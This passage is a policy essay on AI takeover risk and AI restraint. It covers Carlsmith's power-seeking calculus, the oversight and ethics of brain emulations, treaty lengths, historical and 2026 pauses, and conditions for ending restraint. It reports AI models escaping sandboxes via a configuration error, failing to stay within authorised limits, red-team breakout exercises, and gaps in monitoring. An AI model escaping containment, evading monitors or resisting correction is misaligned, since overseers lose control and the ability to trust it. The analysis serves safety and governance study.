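Carlsmith agrees that enhanced people would inherit human motives, but he doubts that this would make them safe. He thinks the usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power, that power is useful for almost any goal, applies about as strongly to people.

In Carlsmith's framework, an agent deciding whether to seize power compares its best honest option with its best dishonest one. It considers how good the honest option is, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, and how likely and how bad failure would be. His example is an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking its payment system.

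The same comparison can tempt someone with good intentions. Suppose an enhanced researcher wants above all to prevent a catastrophe, and scores outcomes from 0 to 100 by how well they serve that aim. Working under supervision scores 60, because she thinks her supervisors are slow and easily pressured. Taking control scores 90 and a failed attempt scores 0. She also subtracts 20 for the lying and coercion involved, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If p is the chance of success, she will prefer to take over when

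90p − 20 > 60

This requires a chance of success above 89%. If she finds a way to do it that troubles her conscience less, subtracting only 5 points, the threshold falls to 72%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't require selfish or alien motives.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith writes that, according to the classic argument for AI takeover, even an AI with perfect long-term values would find a way to take over that its moral scruples allowed. The future might go well afterwards, but people would still have lost control of it. Carlsmith doesn't accept the argument's assumption that takeover would be very easy. The danger from enhanced people likewise depends on how many good opportunities to take over they would have.

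Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an agent wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Ordinary people have few opportunities to take over, and nobody expects a colleague to be trustworthy with unlimited power. Carlsmith thinks people feel safe around one another largely because their options are limited, since history doesn't show humans routinely refusing to take over when they could. He therefore wouldn't assume that enhanced people would be safe if they had the options that advanced AIs might have.

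Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this, because slow enhancement and a well-designed institution limit what the researchers can do. But safety then comes from those limits as well as inherited motives, and developers could place limits on AIs too.

People are also hard to correct. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its overseers shut it down or change its goals. Carlsmith thinks humans may be "nice" by default but aren't especially corrigible, since they resist death and brainwashing. If overseers found a flaw in an emulation's motives and tried to fix it, the emulation would have the same reasons to object as any other person.

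An AI may not need human-like motives to be safe. Carlsmith would aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, without expecting them to want the same future that people want. Such an AI could have strange motives and still behave well, just as an image classifier can reliably recognise cats without seeing them the way people do. Developers also work much harder on an AI's motives than anyone would on an emulation's, which are copied from the scanned person, so Carlsmith suggests the AI's may be easier to get right.

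Carlsmith presents this only as a possibility. Strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and obedience may be unnatural for a very intelligent mind. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power. His objections weaken the case for trusting enhanced people, but they don't show that AIs would be more trustworthy.

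Human motives might still matter if a takeover happened. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether people's values would remain similar if each person thought them through and had the power to act on them fully. Someone who wants to maximise happiness and someone who only wants to minimise suffering agree on most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. He still thinks many humans would use such power far better than a misaligned AI would, for example by not killing everyone. A takeover by enhanced people would probably be less terrible than one by misaligned AIs, but that doesn't show that enhanced people wouldn't take over.

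### What human history can show

Nobody has enhanced a person far beyond the normal human range or run a human emulation, so there is no direct evidence of how either would behave. The closest evidence comes from people who have held great power with few checks. George Washington resigned his command in 1783 after winning a war and later left the presidency after two terms, while Stalin used his power to kill enormous numbers of people.

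Counting how many powerful people have abused their power wouldn't show how often an ordinary person would, because most people who gain great power have spent years seeking it. An enhancement project could choose people who had shown no such ambition. But a candidate who secretly wanted power would have a reason to seem altruistic, and developers face the same difficulty when they test an AI for hidden aims.

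Even Stalin depended on soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders. Someone who could make loyal copies of themselves would need far fewer other people, so emulations may be more dangerous than history suggests.

Institutions have a more encouraging record. Courts, elections and audits restrain officials in many countries, though they sometimes fail. The American military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons, so that nobody can carry out certain tasks alone. These safeguards rely on different people of roughly equal ability checking each other. Enhanced researchers might outwit their auditors, and a two-person rule would achieve little if both people were copies of the same researcher.

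### Copies and the people who own them

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what might happen once emulations are cheap to copy. An employer could save the state of a rested, alert worker, run a copy for a short task, then delete it and start another for the next job. It could also test different training or software changes on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that resisted deletion would be less productive, so Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

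Copying would also give overseers a new way to establish trust. They could put copies of one saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, then use only a version that passed. They could stop each copy's values from drifting by returning it to that state after a limited time.

Resetting a copy erases what it has learned. At 100 times human speed, a month of experience takes a little over seven hours, so a copy reset after each month of experience would have to leave notes for its successor about three times a day. A copy that kept its memories for a calendar year would live through another century, and nobody knows what that would do to a person's values.

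Copies with the same values could coordinate unusually well. According to Shulman, a government could fill its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal person, and even assign a copy to watch each resident. The copies could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. He also describes how rival states could send joint teams of emulated inspectors into each other's facilities, then reset the inspectors so that they couldn't pass on military secrets. Such inspections might help countries maintain a halt.

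Trusting an emulation also means trusting whoever controls its hardware, because they could edit it. Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who expects investors to make trillions of copies of a few dozen people and choose among trillions of ways to tweak each one. He expects these copies to accept long hours, near-subsistence wages and death. An overseer needs independence and good judgement, but investors might prefer workers who never question an instruction.

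Shulman warns that competition could force even careful owners of emulations to adopt changes that raise productivity but risk insanity or altered values. Countries that banned such changes might lose power to those that allowed them. He suggests carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations. This would be easier if the halt on AI also restricted commercial emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point" but thinks it may help people build safe AI.

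Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger probably depends on the order of the research. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. A long halt on AI could therefore make emulation more dangerous if chips kept improving, since the first emulation could immediately run fast and as many copies.

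Eckersley and Sandberg also think much depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power from theft, but it could destabilise international politics if computing power is easy to steal. They tentatively favour open research because they see some reason to think people can keep the computers secure. During a halt, however, research on how brains learn might have to stay secret because it could be used in AI.

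### A thousand copies of one researcher

If a project ran 1,000 copies of one trusted researcher at 100 times human speed, the copies would do 100,000 researcher-years of thinking in one calendar year. Kokotajlo imagines that speed for the AIs in Plan A, but current estimates suggest that emulations would run much more slowly.

The next table shows what their overseers would face if each copy produced one result per year of its own experience and a human reviewer could check 50 results a year. A weekend here lasts from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

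| Speed | Researcher-years per calendar year | What each copy experiences over a weekend | Human reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1,000 | 2.7 days | 20 |
| 5 times | 5,000 | 13 days | 100 |
| 100 times | 100,000 | Nearly 9 months | 2,000 |

At the highest speed, 20 reviewers could check only 1% of the results. If the copies planted hidden flaws in ten of the 100,000 results, a random 1% sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers would still have to recognise the flaw.

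The copies could review one another's work at their own speed, but they would share the same blind spots, so approval from a thousand of them might be little more reliable than approval from one. And if the copies had a shared reason to hide something, the reviewers would have it too.

A project could reduce this problem by emulating different people. It might run 100 copies of each of ten researchers with different training and political views, and require emulations of at least two different researchers to approve any important decision. This wouldn't help with mistakes that all ten shared, but it would make it harder for the emulations to collude secretly.

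Someone overseeing a thousand AIs would face many of the same difficulties as someone overseeing a thousand emulations, since AIs also work fast, share errors with their copies and sometimes recognise tests. But the emulations' overseer would start out knowing more about them. Colleagues may have known the original researcher for decades and might notice if a copy began to reason or behave unlike that person, and people also have some idea of what tempts other people.

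Overseers have better tools for overseeing AIs than emulated humans. Developers can retrain an AI or build it for a narrow task, and if it reasons in words, they can read some of its reasoning. Nobody knows how to reliably read an emulated person's thoughts from the activity of billions of simulated neurons. Overseers may also be more willing to shut down an AI than an emulated colleague who asks them not to.

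Emulations might be easier to trust in a smaller role. For example, 50 emulations, copied from several different people and running at five times human speed, could judge the most disputed arguments that AI researchers produced. They would do 250 researcher-years of work a year. The project would give up most of the extra thinking that emulations could provide, but on the table's assumptions, five human reviewers could check all of their work.

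### Consent and the moral standing of emulations

An emulation that thinks and feels like a person may deserve the same moral concern as a person. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores this through a fictional emulation called Emma. In the story, after a series of disasters, governments ban AI beyond the 2030 level. By 2080, researchers see emulation as a promising way forward that the ban doesn't cover. A company then builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers.

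The company tests whether Emma is safe by making her believe she has escaped, then giving her fake opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including deception, brainwashing, confinement, unpaid work and the destruction of many of her earlier versions. Several of these are safety measures. For example, to find out what Emma would do if she were free, the company has to make her believe she is. Emma might say she agrees to all this, but Bradley and Saad think her consent would mean little if the company had used deception and brainwashing to produce it.

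The company could argue that Emma's life is good overall, and that without the tests it would never have created her. Bradley and Saad reply that benefits don't generally cancel wrongs. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. A pleasant life for later versions of Emma also wouldn't help the versions the company had already destroyed. Bradley and Saad would delay creating such minds until someone has solved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

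A project could avoid some of the wrongs by emulating a single volunteer. Before the scan, an alignment researcher might agree to be copied, tested and deleted, and every copy would remember agreeing. Shulman thinks some people would accept deletion as long as other copies carried on. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the survey didn't ask about a copy who faces deletion while others continue.

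A copy might also change its mind about the work, and meaningful consent includes the right to withdraw. Overseers who reset that copy to an earlier state would erase its objection along with its memories. A project that respected such objections would have to let those copies stop working and go on living, so it might soon be responsible for a growing population of retired emulations.

Moral questions would arise even before anyone emulated a person, because researchers would first test their methods on animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them.

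Treating human emulations well could also make them safer, because they would have less to gain from taking over. The well-meaning researcher in the earlier example scored work under supervision at 60. If fair pay, free time and a say in decisions raised that score to 75, she would reject even a takeover that was certain to succeed if her moral objections lowered its score by 20 points. But money, free time and influence would also give an emulation more ways to act without permission, so its overseers would have to accept less control over it.

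## How long restraint can last, and what past pauses produced

Plan A would take about ten years to reach superintelligence, and enhancement and emulation would probably take decades without powerful AI. None of these routes would work if restraint lasted only two years. How long restraint lasts depends mainly on how many of the people able to build advanced AI agree to hold back, and on how well they can verify that the others are doing so.

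### The lengths of time on offer

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how much time for safety work different levels of political will would provide. Strong international cooperation would provide about ten years, action by the US government one to three years, and a leading company willing to use up its lead two to nine months. With less support, a small team inside a company would do what it could with limited computing power. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in the ten-year case and 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the AI Futures Project's similar plan at 15%, about twice Greenblatt's figure, so even people who work together on these plans disagree about what ten years would achieve.

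In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and other governance researchers at MIRI draft a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They want every country to join, because a smaller group would gain little time before someone outside it caught up.

| Who holds back | Time gained | Whose estimate or proposal |
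|---|---|---|
| A leading company, using its lead | 2–9 months | Greenblatt |
| The United States alone | About 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
| American companies, under US government action | 1–3 years | Greenblatt |
| The United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
| AI companies, by agreeing to limit their pace | "An extra year or two" | Amodei |
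| Many countries, under strong cooperation | About 10 years | Greenblatt |
| Nearly all countries, under MIRI's draft | No fixed end, possibly decades | Scher and colleagues |

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps decently longer. He is much less hopeful about decades, mostly because of algorithms.

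### Better algorithms and hidden projects

Inspectors can look for large data centres, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developer stands still, a rival with a share s of its computing power catches up after

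halving time × log₂(1/s)

| Rival's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5% | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

A pause might slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people would work on it and they would have less computing power for experiments. Automated research could speed that progress up.

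The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips sit in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors could trace most of the others through the records of companies such as Nvidia. The project thinks a government using the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach dangerous AI, whereas the middle column gives four years. The two figures measure different things, because the formula gives the time needed to match a leader who has stopped, and that leader may still be some way short of dangerous AI. Even so, algorithms would have to improve at only about 40% of their recent pace for the formula to give ten years.

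The same arithmetic applies to MIRI's treaty, which would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. That is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is 100 times the lower one, so if the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, a run too small to need approval could match today's largest permitted run in less than four and a half years.

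The draft deals with this by letting its governing council change the limits and by restricting research into better algorithms. Its drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Carlsmith thinks a government could probably enforce a ban like this within its own borders. But he fears that rivals who don't trust each other would need a frightening amount of surveillance to check for secret theoretical work.

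### Why countries leave

Countries can also break an agreement openly. Carlsmith disputes the common view that each country gains by racing no matter what the other does. He gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if only your country rushes, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if neither does.

Suppose a government values a future led by its own country at 100, a shared one at 60, and a disaster at 0. If it sees a 10% risk of disaster when both countries hold back, the expected value of holding back is 0.9 × 60, or 54. If it sees a 50% risk when it rushes alone, the expected value of rushing is 0.5 × 100, or 50. It therefore prefers to hold back, provided it expects its rival to do the same. But a new president who puts the risk of rushing at only 30% would value rushing at 70 and leave the agreement, as would anyone who put that risk below 46%. These values are invented,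 but an election could end a treaty in this way without any new evidence about AI.

Past treaties often ended because a country's interests changed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it, because it wanted missile defences. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until it lapsed in 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty, before it expired.

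*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed these and other agreements on weapons and the environment. None set conditions for declaring the problem solved and ending the treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. Governments would therefore have few precedents for writing an AI treaty that ends once the problem is solved.

Approving new AI systems could also strain an agreement. Within one country, companies can show a regulator their secrets without revealing them to competitors. An international body would employ people from rival states, so the United States might assume that anything it disclosed in a safety case would soon reach China, where a secret project could use it. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle to any cooperative treaty that lets development continue. Plan A avoids the problem by making frontier research public,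 but the leading country would have to give up its advantage in algorithms.

### What earlier pauses produced

Scientists and companies have paused dangerous work before, though never for as long as most of these plans require.

| Pause | Length | Main product | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 to 1976 | Containment rules | Work resumed under official guidelines |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | 2014 to 2017 | A review process for risky proposals | Funding resumed, subject to review |
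| Six-month AI pause sought in 2023 | None | None | It never began |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Training resumed |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Several weeks | Security and alignment work | Temporary by design |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Software patches and tighter network limits | Training resumed on 1 October |
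| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Security and alignment work planned | January at the earliest |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging case. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, scientists agreed that most of this work could go ahead with precautions matched to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year. During the same period, Roy Curtiss and colleagues developed a technical safeguard, a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that could barely survive outside a laboratory.

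Researchers could test that safeguard by checking whether the bacteria survived in ordinary conditions, but they can learn much less about a superintelligence by testing a weak AI. Berg's colleagues also worked in a small field, with far less money at stake than AI companies have now.

Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous or easier to spread, usually to learn how natural viruses might change. During the American pause, officials commissioned a study of the research's risks and benefits, and in 2017 the government began requiring a special review before it would fund the riskiest proposals. The review gave officials a procedure for deciding what to fund, but it didn't settle whether the research was worth the danger. In May 2025 a presidential order again stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

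The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies and outside experts would have spent the time writing shared safety rules. No leading company stopped, and by the following March Google and Anthropic had released models of roughly GPT-4's ability.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some work in 2026 after their own models caused trouble. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, following the July attack on Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models it intended to deploy. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

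OpenAI used its two-week training pause to separate its research systems more strictly from the internet and monitor its strongest models more closely. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It still needs that computing power after the pause ends, so a company that monitors this closely gives less careful competitors a small, continuing advantage.

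These improvements weren't enough. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. One of the flaws the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the work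 also made other people's systems safer.

In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

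Anthropic's August measures aimed both to contain its models and to improve their motives. It paused its higher-risk training environments, halted external cyber evaluations and moved roughly 150 engineers as part of a push on security and alignment. Removing a training environment that rewards bad behaviour can do both. Anthropic's November delay has the same two aims, but there are no results yet.

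OpenAI's fixes are what Carlsmith calls option control, because they limit what a misaligned model can do. They widen the safety range a little, but they don't explain why its models kept trying to get out, or show how to train one that wouldn't. The pauses weren't necessarily too short to research those questions. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found useful training methods within 48 hours, although these addressed known failures in small models. OpenAI spent the time dealing with an emergency. A longer pause would leave more time for alignment research, but only if somebody set aside people and computing power for it.

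### A full stop or a slow climb

AI Futures prefers Plan A to Plan S, the full stop, because it thinks even a well-run stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and start another race. If Plan A collapsed, people would at least have used the time to do alignment research with stronger AIs than a stop would allow.

They think Plan S, a stop, is better if the deal is stable and stronger AIs would add more danger than help, while Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and those AIs are useful and controllable. They also think the best version of Plan S would assume the deal will end and use the first few years to work out how to resume AI development.

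Defenders of a full stop make three main replies:

- Governments that have stopped can choose slow scaling later. It is harder to go the other way, because people can't easily get rid of a capability once they know how to build it.
- Plan A's exit is no clearer than MIRI's. Both would leave officials to judge safety cases when the time comes, and those officials will know more than anyone does today.
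- A slowdown is dangerous too. An AI able to solve the hard parts of alignment may already be too capable to control.

The option to scale later is valuable only if the stop lasts long enough for somebody to use it. If the stop collapses after eight years, the world will have neither the stronger AIs nor much experience of containing them. Supporters of Plan A cite their tabletop games, in which agreements of this kind often broke down, but the games are weak evidence about how real governments would act.

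The complaint about exits is mostly right, since nobody has written a test for superintelligence that officials could apply today. But Plan A's regulators would practice on smaller decisions first, whereas MIRI's draft would restrict much of the research that might produce a safety case. Supporters of Plan A accept that if MIRI's governing body began approving new systems, its plan would look a lot like Plan A.

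The disagreement about danger is harder to settle by argument, because it depends on whether people can contain expert-level AIs while using them for research. A cautious government could combine the two plans by stopping AI development first and resuming only after containment had worked on existing models. But a fragile deal may not last that long.

Governments could also make a stop last longer by dismantling chip factories and the machines used in them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence. A sudden race would be much slower, but the few chips that escaped destruction would become more valuable to a secret project.

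### Dry tinder

Plan A, by contrast, would limit software but keep adding chips, letting computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The fire he fears is an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

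| When the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | How long a one-year explosion would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 times | 1 times | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Banned algorithms would build up too, because companies would publish them even when regulators thought them too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could then apply them all at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to do this, so each would have a reason to break the deal before another did.

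The planners' answer, according to 80,000 Hours, is to destroy any computing power built after the deal if the deal breaks down. Each country would control kill switches for its rival's machines. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the other side could easily reach them.

Davidson doubts this would work. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. A country that broke the deal could also copy its models elsewhere and send troops to defend its data centres. He worries most that the other side wouldn't use its power to destroy the violator's data centres. If the United States cheated, China would have to sacrifice its own data centres, and perhaps its robots and chip factories, to destroy America's. By then, those might make up most of its economy. China's threat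 might therefore not be credible, particularly if its leaders no longer feared misaligned AI.

How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. To use invented figures, suppose Plan A carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if it holds and an 80% risk if it collapses. If the risk without a deal is 50%, Plan A is safer as long as its chance of collapse is below 57%. If the risk without a deal is only 20%, the chance of collapse has to be below 14%. This is why Davidson thinks his objection matters little to people who are almost certain of disaster and a lot to people who aren't.

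Davidson would start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less fuel for a sudden jump in AI progress, and governments could still add chips later if they needed to. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Freezing chips might also force developers to give up readable chains of thought, which they could keep if they had more chips. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

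### Conditions for ending restraint

A treaty with no end date needs some other way to finish, and its supporters have proposed several.

MIRI's draft suggests four possible conditions but leaves their details open: an alignment field with a several-year record of solving problems, established agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. A public statement from October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead.

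The campaign group PauseAI would allow superintelligence only if people could control it and that control were strongly democratic. It would also forbid the deployment of models with dangerous capabilities, as judged by common standards and independent testers. Taken literally, this ban would rule out superintelligence permanently, because any system that outperforms human experts at nearly everything would be capable of serious harm.

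Some of these are much easier to measure than others:

| Condition | How people could measure it | What the measurement could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | Polls or referendums | Whether the system is safe |
| Scientific consensus | Surveys of researchers | Errors that most researchers share |
| A record of solving alignment problems | Predictions about new models, checked afterwards | Problems that appear only in superintelligence |
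| Controls on misuse | Attempts by paid testers to defeat them | Attacks the testers didn't try |
| A global AI project | Whether it exists and who governs it | Whether it knows how to align its systems |
| No dangerous capabilities | Capability tests | Abilities that a model hides |
| Controllability | No accepted measure | – |

The record of checked predictions looks like the best of these, because it tests the knowledge that a mature alignment science would need. Officials could decide in advance how many predictions researchers had to make and how often they had to be right.

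Finke grades types of conditions for lifting restrictions by how accurately they reflect the danger and how easily countries could verify them. None gets the top grade for both. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but inaccurate. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is accurate but harder to verify. An absence of AI incidents is easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an incident. Companies that wanted the restrictions lifted would work hard to meet the wording of any condition without necessarily making AI safer.

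Finke describes a test in which Zou and colleagues paid people to spend a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful answers in ten test cases. Nobody succeeded in all ten, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the original test would have relaxed its limits too early.

Finke would therefore set a five-year limit and create an organisation to propose the conditions in the meantime. If countries couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could also leave on four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Leaving the conditions until later is more realistic than expecting governments to settle them at the start. But the agreement could still end after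 five or seven years because its members couldn't agree, even if nobody had shown that it was safe to continue AI development.

### Social reform during a pause

Some supporters of a pause care less about technical research than about how society makes decisions about AI. They would use the time to reduce the competitive pressure behind the AI race, improve public decision-making and establish new rights, such as the right to have a human review an important decision. They think development can stop before anyone settles these matters, just as people put out a house fire before deciding how to rebuild.

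The campaigner Holly Elmore imagines a pause giving the public more say over how much AI to build, and governments time to deal with lost jobs and concentrated wealth. She also expects a pause to help independent science. Peer review is so slow that academics usually publish on models at least a year old, while many of the experts who know the newest models depend on the AI industry. If models stopped changing so quickly, outsiders could catch up and form their own view. Elmore leaves open whether alignment is possible.

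Reform of this kind seems achievable, since the biology pauses mainly produced rules and review procedures. It also requires no scientific breakthrough and could begin with existing models. Better institutions might help a treaty last longer and make officials less likely to approve a dangerous system under pressure.

But institutions can only act on what researchers have learned. A well-run regulator with no reliable test for alignment could refuse every new system, which might be wise, or approve one on weak evidence. Reform and research draw on mostly different people, so a government could pay for both. Each would depend most on the other at the end of a pause, when the public has to decide whether to accept a risk that only specialists can estimate.
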